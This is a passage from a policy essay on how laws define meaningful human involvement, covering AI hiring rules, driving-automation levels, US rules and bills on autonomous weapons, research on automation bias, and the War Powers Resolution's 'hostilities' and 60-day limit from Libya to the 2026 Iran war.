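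Separate employment discrimination rules still protect Californian job applicants when the narrower privacy rule does not apply. These rules, in force since October 2025, cover systems that make or merely "facilitate" a decision about a job. A ranking tool could therefore be outside the privacy rules because a manager reviews its results, but still be subject to the discrimination rules.

### Cars that need watching

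Regulators of driverless cars generally use a scale published by SAE International, an engineering society. Its levels describe how the car and the driver divide the work.

| Level | What the car does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Drive and supervise |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Supervise constantly |
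| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

The main legal boundary lies between Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation, and it depends on the role the manufacturer designed for the driver. Two cars could steer, brake and change lanes equally well, but the one whose manufacturer requires constant supervision would be at Level 2.

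California used this boundary to decide which companies needed a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Permit holders had to report collisions and the occasions when a driver had to take over. In 2020, Tesla told the state that its "Full Self-Driving" feature for city streets was a Level 2 system, so customers could use it on public roads without Tesla having to report how often they took over. The classification was correct under the scale, but it meant that the state collected less information about a system supervised by thousands of ordinary drivers than about prototypes supervised by trained test drivers.

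Drivers often failed to supervise Level 2 systems. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, another such system. In 2024 it reported 211 in which the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. The crashes show that a legal duty to supervise does not ensure that drivers watch the road. They do not show whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving, because the count leaves out crashes that it prevented.

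Nevada's 2011 driverless car law had the opposite problem, because it covered ordinary cars with collision avoidance. The law required a vehicle to use "artificial intelligence". *The governance misspecification problem* records that the legislature defined this as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". A car that brakes for a pedestrian meets that definition. The law also required the car to drive without a human's "active intervention", but this did not exclude such cars, because the law set no minimum time for the human to be inactive.

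The replacement, enacted in 2013, covered technology that can drive a car without a human's "active control or monitoring", and expressly excluded driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Adding "monitoring" solved the problem with ordinary cars, but it also meant that a car could do all the steering and braking and still fall outside the definition if it needed someone to watch. Few cars on sale in 2013 could do that much, so the exclusion was nearly harmless. It mattered more as driver assistance improved. The exemption for computers in the 1992 law on home recording drifted in the same way.

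A law can avoid the boundary by having an outcome trigger the duty. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. A fatal crash triggers a report whether or not a driver was supposed to be watching.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and American officials have explained that the phrase does not require a person to control each shot. A commander's decision about where, when and why to use a weapon can be enough.

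A separate definition triggers the directive's special review. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, but the 2023 text exempts several groups:

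- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, so long as they target objects such as missiles and not people
- supervised systems that protect remotely operated or autonomous vehicles in the same way
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

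The exemption for defensive systems is easy to justify because there is no time to deliberate about an incoming missile. But supervisors of those weapons also have the least time to correct a mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, even though operators were supervising both batteries.

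In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer Major Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the military should stop describing systems by whether a human is "in the loop". He objects that the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, and that whether someone is in the loop depends on what the loop includes. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the driver is in the loop if it includes steering and the decision to switch the system on, but merely watches from outside if it includes only keeping a safe speed and distance. The same ambiguity affects the Air Force's planned drone "wingmen", whose pilots would give broad commands from another aircraft and leave the details to software. DiNapoli prefers a standard of "meaningful human control", established at several stages of a weapon's development and use.

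He also identifies a gap in the rules for software that helps find targets. A program that lists people or buildings to strike does not fire anything, so it is not obviously a weapon. If an officer approves a name on the list, the weapon then used is at most semi-autonomous. In 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers using a system called Lavender sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person it marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. Israel's military disputed the account and said its analysts examine targets independently. If Abraham's account is accurate, a human selected every target in the legal sense but contributed very little to the decision.

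American forces used AI targeting tools to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that to check each target, because many people worked in parallel and the military could prepare strikes in advance. An outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, and for how long, to tell whether they exercised much judgment.

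### Two bills that would put human control into law

Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* compares statutory limits on military AI that two Democratic senators proposed in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would forbid the military to kill with autonomous weapons unless people exercised "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". It would also ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense could waive the limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security.

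Putting the directive's phrase into a statute would stop a future secretary from deleting it but not from interpreting it loosely, much as presidents have argued that strikes that put no American troops at risk are not "hostilities". Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole that would probably make the bill meaningless. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions in both bills "very strict" because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation, but he conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress.

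Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would bar the Pentagon from using or fielding a fully autonomous weapon until Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. For other "high-consequence" uses, including lethal targeting and nuclear command, senior officials would have to approve them and notify Congress. But the bill leaves out semi-autonomous, non-lethal and defensive systems.

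The Pentagon therefore has a strong interest in how "semi-autonomous" is defined. If an operator approves each target, a weapon might not need an act of Congress, even if the approval takes seconds. The rules on lethal targeting might still apply, but they depend on officials inside the department. González objected that one of those officials would be Emil Michael, an under secretary and former Uber executive who strongly favors military AI.

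The senators hoped to use the annual defense authorization act, which Congress treats as must-pass. Slotkin thought her text would probably be in the base version and took this as a sign of support from both parties. Gillibrand planned to offer parts of hers as an amendment. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict said requiring a vote of Congress was preferable to waivers when a weapon could kill civilians with almost no human involvement. Gillibrand's rule would prohibit autonomous weapons until Congress agrees, whereas a waiver lets an official act unless Congress objects.

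### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

All these rules assume that a person improves the decision, and experiments give only limited support for that. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily "automation bias". In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students a reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, those students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students with only the instruments. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed was wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

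Professionals also follow wrong automated suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. These radiologists had the training, the images and full authority to disagree, so they would probably satisfy all three of California's conditions.

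Human review worked better at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could draw on the caller's account and other records, which probably helped. This was an accident in one office, not a controlled experiment, but it involved real decisions.

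Mistakes also become harder to catch as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search images for tools, as a baggage screener might search for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If the same applies to checking AI, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves. The system would still make fewer mistakes overall, but the reviewer would contribute less, and a legal test based only on whether a human took part would not reflect that change.

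### Testing whether the involvement is real

Officials could measure several things to distinguish a real reviewer from a token one, and a company could manipulate each of them.

Time per case is the simplest measure of human involvement. If two employees with 150 working hours each handle 10,000 applications in a month, they have an average of 108 seconds per application. An inspector can calculate this from payroll records and the number of decisions, which are harder to falsify than a log of how long each file stayed open, since reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else. But a minimum time per case would waste effort on easy cases, and a few long reviews can raise the average even if thousands of others were instant.

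A reviewer also needs information that the machine did not use, or at least the evidence behind its recommendation. Companies can meet a requirement to provide this by attaching a long file that nobody reads. A better check is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. This guards against automation bias but removes most of the savings from using the machine. Staff who expect their employer to compare the answers may also try to guess what the machine will recommend.

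A company can give its reviewers authority on paper to overrule the system and then require a written justification only when they do. Inspectors would therefore have to look at how the company treats reviewers who disagree with the system, including whether it sets targets for how fast they work or how often they agree.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the machine can mislead in both directions, though it seems more objective. A reviewer who agrees 99 percent of the time may be careless, or the machine may be right 99 percent of the time. Requiring a minimum rate would make things worse. Suppose a system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and its operator must show that reviewers overrule 5 percent of its decisions. Reviewers could meet that target by overruling 500 cases at random, which on average would correct 25 errors and reverse 475 correct decisions.

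The most informative test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans. A company that designs its own test can make the errors obvious or warn its staff, so the regulator would have to choose the cases and the timing. Such tests are practical for loans and job applications, where officials can submit invented files and cancel the results. Tests involving weapons would mostly have to take place in exercises, where operators may be more careful than they are after weeks of approving real targets.

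## How did drones take military strikes outside the word "hostilities"?

The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution applies to "hostilities," and whether a military operation counts has come to depend on whether American troops are in danger. Government lawyers first defined the word that way in 1975, and the definition became much more useful to presidents once drones could carry out strikes for months with almost no risk to Americans. But technology is only part of the explanation. Presidents had already denied that there were hostilities in places where American troops were dying. And in 2011, Justice Department lawyers thought the Libya campaign still counted as hostilities, even though drones made nearly half the American strikes.

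### What starts the 60 days

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over President Nixon's veto, as the Vietnam War was ending. Its stated purpose, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, is to ensure that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president applies to sending American forces into hostilities and keeping them there.

Section 4(a), in the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirement* (2023), makes the president report to Congress within 48 hours if, without a declaration of war, armed forces go:

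- into hostilities, or into a situation that clearly points to imminent hostilities
- into a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters while equipped for combat, except purely for supply, replacement, repair or training
- to a foreign country in numbers that substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already there

Only actual or imminent hostilities start the 60-day period. Section 5(b), as codified, requires the president to stop using the forces within 60 days of submitting the report, or of the date it was due if that was earlier. This deadline does not apply if Congress declares war, authorizes the operation, extends the period, or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw the forces by certifying that their safety requires it.

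The House committee's report on the bill helps explain why the other two conditions have no deadline. Jensen (2014), in *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, quotes the committee's examples of deployments that would have required a report to Congress, including sending marines to Thailand in 1962 and President Kennedy's increase in military advisers in Vietnam from 700 to 16,000. Congress apparently wanted early notice of such deployments but wanted an automatic deadline only for fighting.

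The 60-day limit therefore depends on the word "hostilities", which is undefined. A president can also report a deployment without stating which condition it meets, which leaves it unclear whether the 60 days have started. Presidents had filed more than 130 reports by 2012. According to Jensen, only one cited the hostilities condition, and it was filed after the seizure of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, when the military action was already over.

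### The definitions of 1973 and 1975

The House committee replaced the phrase "armed conflict" with "hostilities", which it thought somewhat broader. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* quotes the committee's explanation that hostilities included fighting that had begun and "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict.

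In 1975 Congress asked the executive branch how it understood the word "hostilities." The top lawyers at the State and Defense Departments answered that it meant a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with opposing units. They considered hostilities imminent when enemy fire seriously threatened the safety of American forces.

Two navies that face each other without shooting might be in hostilities under the committee's definition, but not under the 1975 one. A strike on people who cannot shoot back also counts as hostilities under the committee's definition, because fighting has begun, but it may not under the 1975 definition, because only one side is firing. This difference probably mattered little at the time, since pilots who bombed a country for weeks could usually expect someone to fire at them. It became important when the technology changed,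 as did the exemption for computers in the 1992 law on home recording.

Just Security argues that the committee's explanation deserves more weight because it came before Congress passed the law, while the 1975 definition came afterwards from an executive branch that had opposed the law. The argument is good, but Congress did not put the explanation into the text. Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, adds in his testimony *Libya and War Powers* (2011) that the vagueness was deliberate. When a congressman asked Senator Jacob Javits, the law's main sponsor, whether "hostilities" was too open to interpretation, Javits agreed that it was vague and said "that decision would be for the President to make".

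### Denying hostilities before armed drones

Koh's testimony also lists cases in which earlier presidents did not apply the 60-day rule even though American troops were fighting. In Lebanon in 1983, attackers killed four marines and wounded several dozen, yet the Reagan administration maintained that the marines were not in hostilities. It did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada that year either, although 1,900 troops landed and nearly twenty died. In 1993, ground combat in Somalia killed more than two dozen American soldiers, and the State Department told Congress that "intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal.

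These claims, which had nothing to do with new weapons, went further than the 1975 definition because the troops were exchanging fire with an enemy.

The Kosovo war of 1999 came closer to a modern air campaign. Dickinson's *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* (2018) describes how NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. The United States flew 62 percent of the missions and had no combat deaths. Drones helped find targets but did not attack them. When the bombing passed 60 days, the Justice Department argued that Congress had authorized it by funding it, although section 8(a) of the Resolution is meant to rule out that argument. Yugoslav forces had fired more than 700 missiles at NATO's pilots, so it would have been hard to argue that the two sides had not exchanged fire.

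### Libya in 2011

American forces began bombing Libya on March 19, 2011, to protect civilians from Muammar Qaddafi's army. President Obama reported the operation to Congress two days later, and NATO soon took over command. Congress had not authorized the operation when the 60 days ended on May 20, but the strikes continued.

On June 28 Koh told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee why the administration thought that the limit did not apply. He gave four reasons:

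- The mission was limited, since the United States was supporting a NATO operation that the UN Security Council had approved.
- American forces were hardly exposed to danger. They had no ground troops in Libya, no casualties and no exchanges of fire.
- There was little risk of escalation into a larger war.
- The military means were limited. Most American flights provided fuel or intelligence, and American strikes hit air defenses or, in the case of Predator drones, particular targets.

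Koh relied on the combination of all four factors, and conceded that he might have reached a different conclusion if any had been missing. He also had to explain why the Defense Department was giving "danger pay" to crews who flew over Libya. He said it gave the same pay to troops in Greece and dozens of other countries where nobody thought there were hostilities.

Drones were more important to the campaign than his description suggests. Dickinson reports that they carried out 145 strikes, almost half the American total, and kept striking until the day Qaddafi died in October. They let the United States continue attacking while its pilots moved into a supporting role, which helped Koh's arguments about danger and means.

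The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions within the executive branch, disagreed with his view that there were no hostilities. In April it had advised that the operation was not a "war" that needed prior approval under the Constitution, partly because the operation did not put American troops at significant risk for long. The two opinions are consistent, because an operation can be too small to be a war and still involve hostilities. The blog emptywheel, in *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar's-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing*, relays a New York Times report that Obama also overrode lawyers at the Defense Department. The committee had invited the overruled lawyers to the hearing, but they declined.

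In his written answers to the committee, *Questions for the Record* (2011), Koh confirmed that the administration still accepted a 1980 Justice Department opinion that Congress may impose a 60-day limit. Because the administration accepted the limit and had failed to get authorization, it could continue only by arguing that the limit did not cover Libya. Koh also wrote that American forces were in an "armed conflict" under international law, but not in "hostilities". The House committee had chosen "hostilities" because it was the broader of the two terms, but Koh was now treating it as the narrower one. He explained that the terms belonged to separate legal tests, and that the test for hostilities depended mainly on the dangers facing American forces.

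The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected Koh's argument the same day. Its *Lugar Amendment Rejecting Obama Libyan War Justification Passes* reports that the committee adopted an amendment from its senior Republican, Richard Lugar, declaring that the Libyan operations were hostilities. The committee's *Authorizing the Limited Use of the US Armed Forces* (2011) records that it then approved the amended resolution 14 to 5, with Lugar voting against it. The resolution would have authorized the campaign, but the full Senate never voted on it. Four days earlier, the House had rejected an authorization 295 to 123 and had also rejected a measure to restrict the campaign's funding. Several leaders of Congress agreed with Koh, so the committee's vote shows strong disagreement but not a settled view across Congress.

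### Refueling planes for the war in Yemen

Air Force tankers with human crews refueled Saudi and allied planes in midair while those countries' pilots bombed Yemen. The Trump administration maintained that American forces were not in hostilities there, as Ma recounts in *The War Powers Resolution and the Concept of Hostilities*.

Congress partly anticipated such support in the Resolution. Under section 8(c), the "introduction" of American forces includes assigning their members to accompany foreign forces engaged in hostilities, or to "participate in the movement of" those forces. Refueling a bomber on its way to a target seems to fit. But Koh had argued in 2011 that the clause creates only a duty to notify Congress, because otherwise assigning a single American adviser to a foreign army at war could start the 60 days. His practical objection is reasonable, but his reading has less support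 in the text, since all three conditions in section 4(a) apply when forces are "introduced".

In 2019 both houses of Congress passed a resolution to end American support for the war in Yemen. It defined hostilities to include "in-flight refueling of non-United States aircraft", as quoted by the advocacy group FCNL. A second resolution, in 2020, treated the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani as hostilities. President Trump vetoed both, and neither became law.

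### The boat strikes of 2025

On September 2, 2025, an American strike hit a boat that the second Trump administration believed was carrying drugs across the Caribbean. The strike killed 11 people, according to *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* (Ravert, 2026). The White House reported it to Congress on September 4, which put the 60-day deadline at November 3. By the day before the deadline, Just Security had counted 15 such strikes and 65 deaths, and Congress had not authorized any of the strikes.

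CNN reported that as the deadline approached, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. Roll Call's *WH* describes a November 3 statement in which a senior official explained the argument. The official said that even at its broadest, the Resolution applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones launched from naval vessels were carrying out most of the strikes, from too far away for anyone on the targeted boats to endanger Americans.

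This argument relied on only one of Koh's four reasons. The United States was not supporting an allied mission, and lethal strikes were the main activity. The risk of escalation was also harder to dismiss, because American forces were gathering near Venezuela. In January 2026 they captured its president, Nicolás Maduro.

The White House cited Justice Department opinions from 1984 and 1994 rather than the Libya precedent. These opinions provide little support, according to *Trump Strikes Killing Inhabitants of Small Boats on Open Sea*, a New York Times report reposted by adamfoxie (2025). The 1994 opinion concerned peacekeepers in Haiti and did not discuss the 60-day limit. The 1984 opinion had one paragraph on the meaning of hostilities, which described both the House committee's broad definition and the narrower one from 1975 without choosing between them. The administration's classified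 opinion on the boat strikes may contain a better argument, but the Justice Department was still resisting its publication in March 2026 (Maurer, 2026, *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*).

The administration's own report is also hard to reconcile with its position. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) notes that the September strike did not send combat-equipped forces into a foreign country or enlarge a force already in one. Of the three conditions in section 4(a), only hostilities could have required a report. Yet by November the administration apparently no longer counted the same kind of strike, against the same kind of target, as hostilities. The administration could answer that it reported the September strike as a courtesy. Presidents usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the Resolution, which avoids admitting that the law required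 them.

### Was the law meant only to protect American troops?

The executive branch has a better case than the November statement suggests. The 60-day limit applies when forces are "introduced" into hostilities, and Koh argued that this wording shows a concern for troops sent into danger. The provision on Congress's power to order a withdrawal refers instead to forces "engaged in hostilities". The 30-day extension also supports this reading, because the president can claim it only for the safety of American forces during a withdrawal, a condition that makes sense for soldiers on the ground but hardly applies to drones.

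In the 1973 debates, members of Congress also talked mostly about soldiers. Jensen collects speeches that refer to "troops" and, in one case, to Americans' "sons". Members feared another Vietnam, where presidents had built up American involvement until Congress had no practical way to end it. A president can call off drone strikes in a day, without having to withdraw an army. The limit can also end an operation without a vote in Congress, which is some reason to reserve it for serious fighting.

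In the 1984 opinion, Theodore Olson also made the broader claim that the executive branch had held "from the very beginning" that the Resolution was not a binding definition of the president's authority to deploy forces. This shows how long presidents have resisted the law, but it does not help decide what "hostilities" means.

The bombing of Cambodia is the best historical evidence against a reading based only on protecting troops. Nixon was bombing the country in 1973 while Congress debated the Resolution and tried to cut off funding for the campaign. Representative Clement Zablocki, one of the law's main authors, said the administration's insistence on bombing for as long as it liked had "really helped" the bill. It is hard to believe that its supporters meant to leave out air campaigns. But the bombers had crews who could be shot down, and the military used its drones in Vietnam for surveillance.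 Cambodia is therefore strong evidence that "hostilities" does not require ground troops, but weaker evidence about strikes that put no American at risk.

Presidents have reported strikes that carried little risk to Americans. Just Security cites the Clinton administration's missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama's attack on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump's strikes on the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. Just Security treats these reports as admissions that such strikes are hostilities. The reports are useful evidence, but a president loses little by reporting an attack that ends long before the 60th day.

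The law's wider purpose also counts against the narrow reading. The Resolution was supposed to make Congress share in decisions that could provoke retaliation or start a larger war, and a strike can do either even if nobody can hit the person who launched it. Jensen thinks the lawmakers were mainly concerned with troops, but acknowledges an objection to this view. The law exempts some deployments not aimed at starting hostilities, such as those purely for supply or training, which suggests that Congress wanted to protect its own right to declare war as well as the safety of soldiers.

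On balance, the House committee's definition fits the law's history better, although the text is ambiguous enough for the executive branch to defend its own. In December 2023, Congress made reporting less dependent on this dispute by requiring a report within 48 hours of any incident in which American forces are involved in "an attack or hostilities". A drone strike is an attack whether or not it endangers an American. However, the new provision sets no deadline for ending the attacks, and a government lawyer could cite it as evidence that Congress does not regard all attacks as hostilities.

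### What drones changed and what lawyers chose

Presidents could already strike from a safe distance with missiles before drones carried weapons, but drones are much better suited to a campaign long enough for the 60-day limit to matter. They can watch an area for hours, attack when a target appears, and return the next day. A president can continue these strikes past the deadline without exposing a pilot to enemy fire.

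Drone operations can also look smaller and safer than they are, because official military casualty figures do not include private contractors. According to Dickinson, keeping a Predator or Reaper on patrol for 24 hours can take about 350 people, many of them contractors. Dickinson argues that drones and contractors together made force politically easier to use and also made new legal arguments possible.

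Comparing Kosovo and Libya supports the view that drones made it easier to argue that strikes were not "hostilities". American pilots faced missiles over Kosovo in 1999, and the government's lawyers argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it. In Libya in 2011, drones did much of the attacking, so the lawyers could argue that American forces were not exchanging fire with the enemy. Two cases cannot prove that drones made the difference, particularly since the Libyan campaign was also much smaller.

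Lawyers chose danger to Americans as the test for hostilities in 1975 and kept to it, although the House committee had offered a different definition. Drones did not force that choice. The lawyers also denied that there were hostilities in Lebanon, where marines were being shot at, and in Yemen, where the dispute was over refueling. In Libya, the administration's lawyers had the same facts but disagreed about whether there were hostilities.

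The boat strikes are an even clearer case of reinterpretation, because no new weapon appeared between September 4 and November 3. The argument may not have depended on drones, since piloted aircraft could probably also have attacked small boats from a safe distance.

Most American drone strikes have not raised the question of what "hostilities" means. Ravert puts the number under Obama at around 500, and the majority were part of the campaign against al-Qaeda and associated groups. Koh told the Senate that Congress had authorized that campaign in 2001, so the 60-day limit did not apply whatever "hostilities" meant. The Obama administration first reported early strikes against the Islamic State in 2014 as separate incidents, but later relied, more controversially, on the 2001 law for that campaign too.

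### Cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Jensen argued in 2014 that new weapons would also fall outside the law's other terms. If "armed forces" means people, as he concludes from the 1973 debates, a president could send machines without sending armed forces. If "introduced" means that troops arrive somewhere, an operator working from an office in the United States has not been introduced. Under Koh's four factors, an operation that was narrow, remote and safe for Americans would rarely count as hostilities.

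Jensen imagines an ally that asks for help against insurgents. The president sends 100 armed drones, which take off from a neighboring country while their pilots sit in Nevada. The drones could destroy the insurgent force without any American entering the country where the fighting takes place. In another example, the president installs autonomous sentry guns around the ally's government buildings. The guns might kill many people, but Jensen expects the executive branch to conclude that the Resolution does not apply.

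His reading of "armed forces" is open to question. He admits that section 8(c) refers separately to "members of" the armed forces, which suggests that "armed forces" alone could mean more than individual people. Drone pilots are also members of the armed forces wherever they sit, so the harder question may be whether they are "introduced". For the boat strikes, the administration did not need to dispute either term. Naval vessels had carried the drones to the region, and the official's argument was about the danger to the vessels' crews.

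The law is even harder to apply to cyber operations. The Stuxnet computer program, which news reports attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed almost 1,000 centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. Jensen argues that the Resolution would surely have come up if the Air Force had bombed the centrifuges. Citing the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, he says that neither President Bush nor President Obama notified Congress of Stuxnet as hostilities. Stuxnet is an imperfect example because intelligence agencies may have run the operation, and the Resolution covers only the armed forces.

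In 2011 the Pentagon told Congress that a cyber operation might not involve introducing armed forces personnel into the area of hostilities, but could still fall under the War Powers Resolution as part of a larger campaign. It promised to assess each case. Congress then affirmed that the military could conduct offensive cyber operations "subject to" the Resolution. This left open whether the Resolution covers a given cyber operation, since it applies only if its conditions are met. Jensen agrees with another scholar, Allison Arnold, that the executive branch is unlikely to treat a cyber operation on its own as hostilities.

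Escalation is the factor most likely to change that answer, because a cyberattack could provoke a serious response. Jensen thinks anonymity reduces this danger. Analysts took almost two years to attribute Stuxnet, and by then Iran had few legal options for responding. But anonymity is a doubtful reason for less oversight, because a country that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong target, and the same secrecy makes it harder for Congress to learn about the attack.

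Jensen's predictions have proved partly right. He expected presidents to conclude that drone strikes did not even require a report, but the White House reported the first boat strike within 48 hours and denied only that the strikes had to stop. So far, the narrow reading of "hostilities" has done more to remove the deadline than to keep Congress uninformed, at least for strikes the public can see.

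Ravert points out that some operations can finish before the law's deadlines, even under a broader definition of "hostilities." If every drone strike and cyber operation counted, a president would still have 60 days, or up to 90 with the extension, before having to stop. The bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 took far less time. A cyberattack could do all its damage before the 48-hour report was due. The military and intelligence committees also split oversight of such operations and do not always share information.

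## How was the 60-day limit stopped and restarted?

A president who admits that American forces have been in hostilities can still avoid the 60-day limit by declaring the hostilities over. When fighting resumes, he reports it as new and claims another 60 days. Ronald Reagan's administration first used this method, which requires no new weapon, in the Persian Gulf in 1987, and presidents of both parties have used it since. The largest example is the war with Iran that began in February 2026. American forces were still exchanging strikes with Iran in December, almost three months after the second 60 days had run out.

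### Reports that do not name the condition

Presidents avoid citing hostilities, the condition that starts the 60 days, by calling their reports only "consistent with" the Resolution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, a history by Congress's own research staff, presidents submitted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, and only the one on the *Mayaguez* cited hostilities. Grimmett (1999), in *The War Powers Resolution*, an earlier history for the same service, counted 76 reports in the law's first 25 years. The pace rose from about three reports a year to about five, and none of the later 92 cited hostilities.

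The deadline legally applies even if the president never files a hostilities report, but in practice someone has to say when the report was due. The Congressional Research Service thinks the time limit has made presidents reluctant to cite the hostilities condition and Congress reluctant to insist on it. Congress did set the date itself once, in 1983, when it passed a law determining that the condition had applied to the marines in Lebanon since August 29. To get Reagan's signature, Congress also had to let them stay another 18 months.

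A report that describes one clash without acknowledging that hostilities have begun also helps a president who wants to treat the next clash as a separate event.

### The Tanker War, the Islamic State and the militias

Iran and Iraq were at war for most of the 1980s, and their attacks on shipping became known as the Tanker War. In May 1987 an Iraqi missile killed 37 American sailors on the USS *Stark*. The navy then began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. That summer an escorted tanker, the *Bridgeton*, hit a mine, and an American fighter fired two missiles at an Iranian aircraft. Reagan reported neither incident to Congress. After more clashes in September he began sending reports "consistent with" the Resolution, and on July 13, 1988, he sent the sixth report on the Gulf.

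The Reagan administration maintained that isolated incidents and defensive reactions did not amount to hostilities. Some of its reports said it "considered the matter closed", according to Just Security's history of the practice, which it calls "salami-slicing". The sixth report came 294 days after September 23, 1987, nearly five times the limit, but no single clash lasted close to 60 days.

The government grouped the same events differently at the International Court of Justice, where Iran had sued over American attacks on its oil platforms. To show that the attacks were proportionate self-defense, American lawyers argued that the court should weigh them against the whole threat from Iran, including a "recurring pattern of attacks", and not just against the Iranian attack immediately before them. The lawyer Todd Buchwald has pointed out the tension between the two positions. They do not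 strictly contradict each other, since a series of separate attacks can show how much force is needed to deter the next one without amounting to a continuous fight. But in both cases the government chose the grouping that left it freer to use force.

The Tanker War is still the strongest example in favor of counting incidents separately, because the reports came about two months apart on average and American forces were mostly responding to attacks by others.

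The 2014 campaign against the Islamic State was harder to divide into separate operations. The Obama administration at first reported operations that really were distinct, such as an airdrop to relieve the siege of Mount Sinjar and strikes to protect the Mosul Dam. Just Security considers this a good-faith effort. During August and September, however, the administration was sending reports almost weekly about strikes on the same enemy. It then stopped reporting the strikes as separate operations and relied on the 2001 authorization against al-Qaeda, which made the 60-day count irrelevant.

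President Biden's administration returned to filing separate reports between October 2023 and January 2024, when American forces in Iraq and Syria retaliated against militias backed by Iran. Those reports span more than 60 days. Biden, like Reagan, could argue that the other side decided when the next incident would happen. But if each incident is counted separately, weekly attacks could continue for a year without reaching the 60-day deadline, because no single incident would last more than a few days. Congress would have far more reason to debate a year of weekly attacks than one isolated clash.

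### The Iran war: from the first strikes to the first deadline

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The president had 48 hours to report, so the 60 days began no later than March 2 and ended on May 1. Reuters gives the same deadline in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (The Straits Times, 2026). On April 7, after 36 of the 60 days, President Trump ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended.

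The United States kept using force during the ceasefire. The navy blockaded Iranian ports, and on April 19 a destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship so that marines could seize it. The administration did not file a new report.

On May 1, the day of the deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been "no exchange of fire" with Iran since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". The phrase "exchange of fire" echoes the executive branch's 1975 definition of hostilities. By declaring that hostilities had ended, Trump conceded that they had begun, which presidents normally avoid doing. He also made clear in the letter that the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026).

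His account was hard to sustain even under the 1975 definition. On May 4, American forces destroyed six Iranian speedboats and shot down drones and cruise missiles aimed at ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The next day, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire.

### The second 60 days

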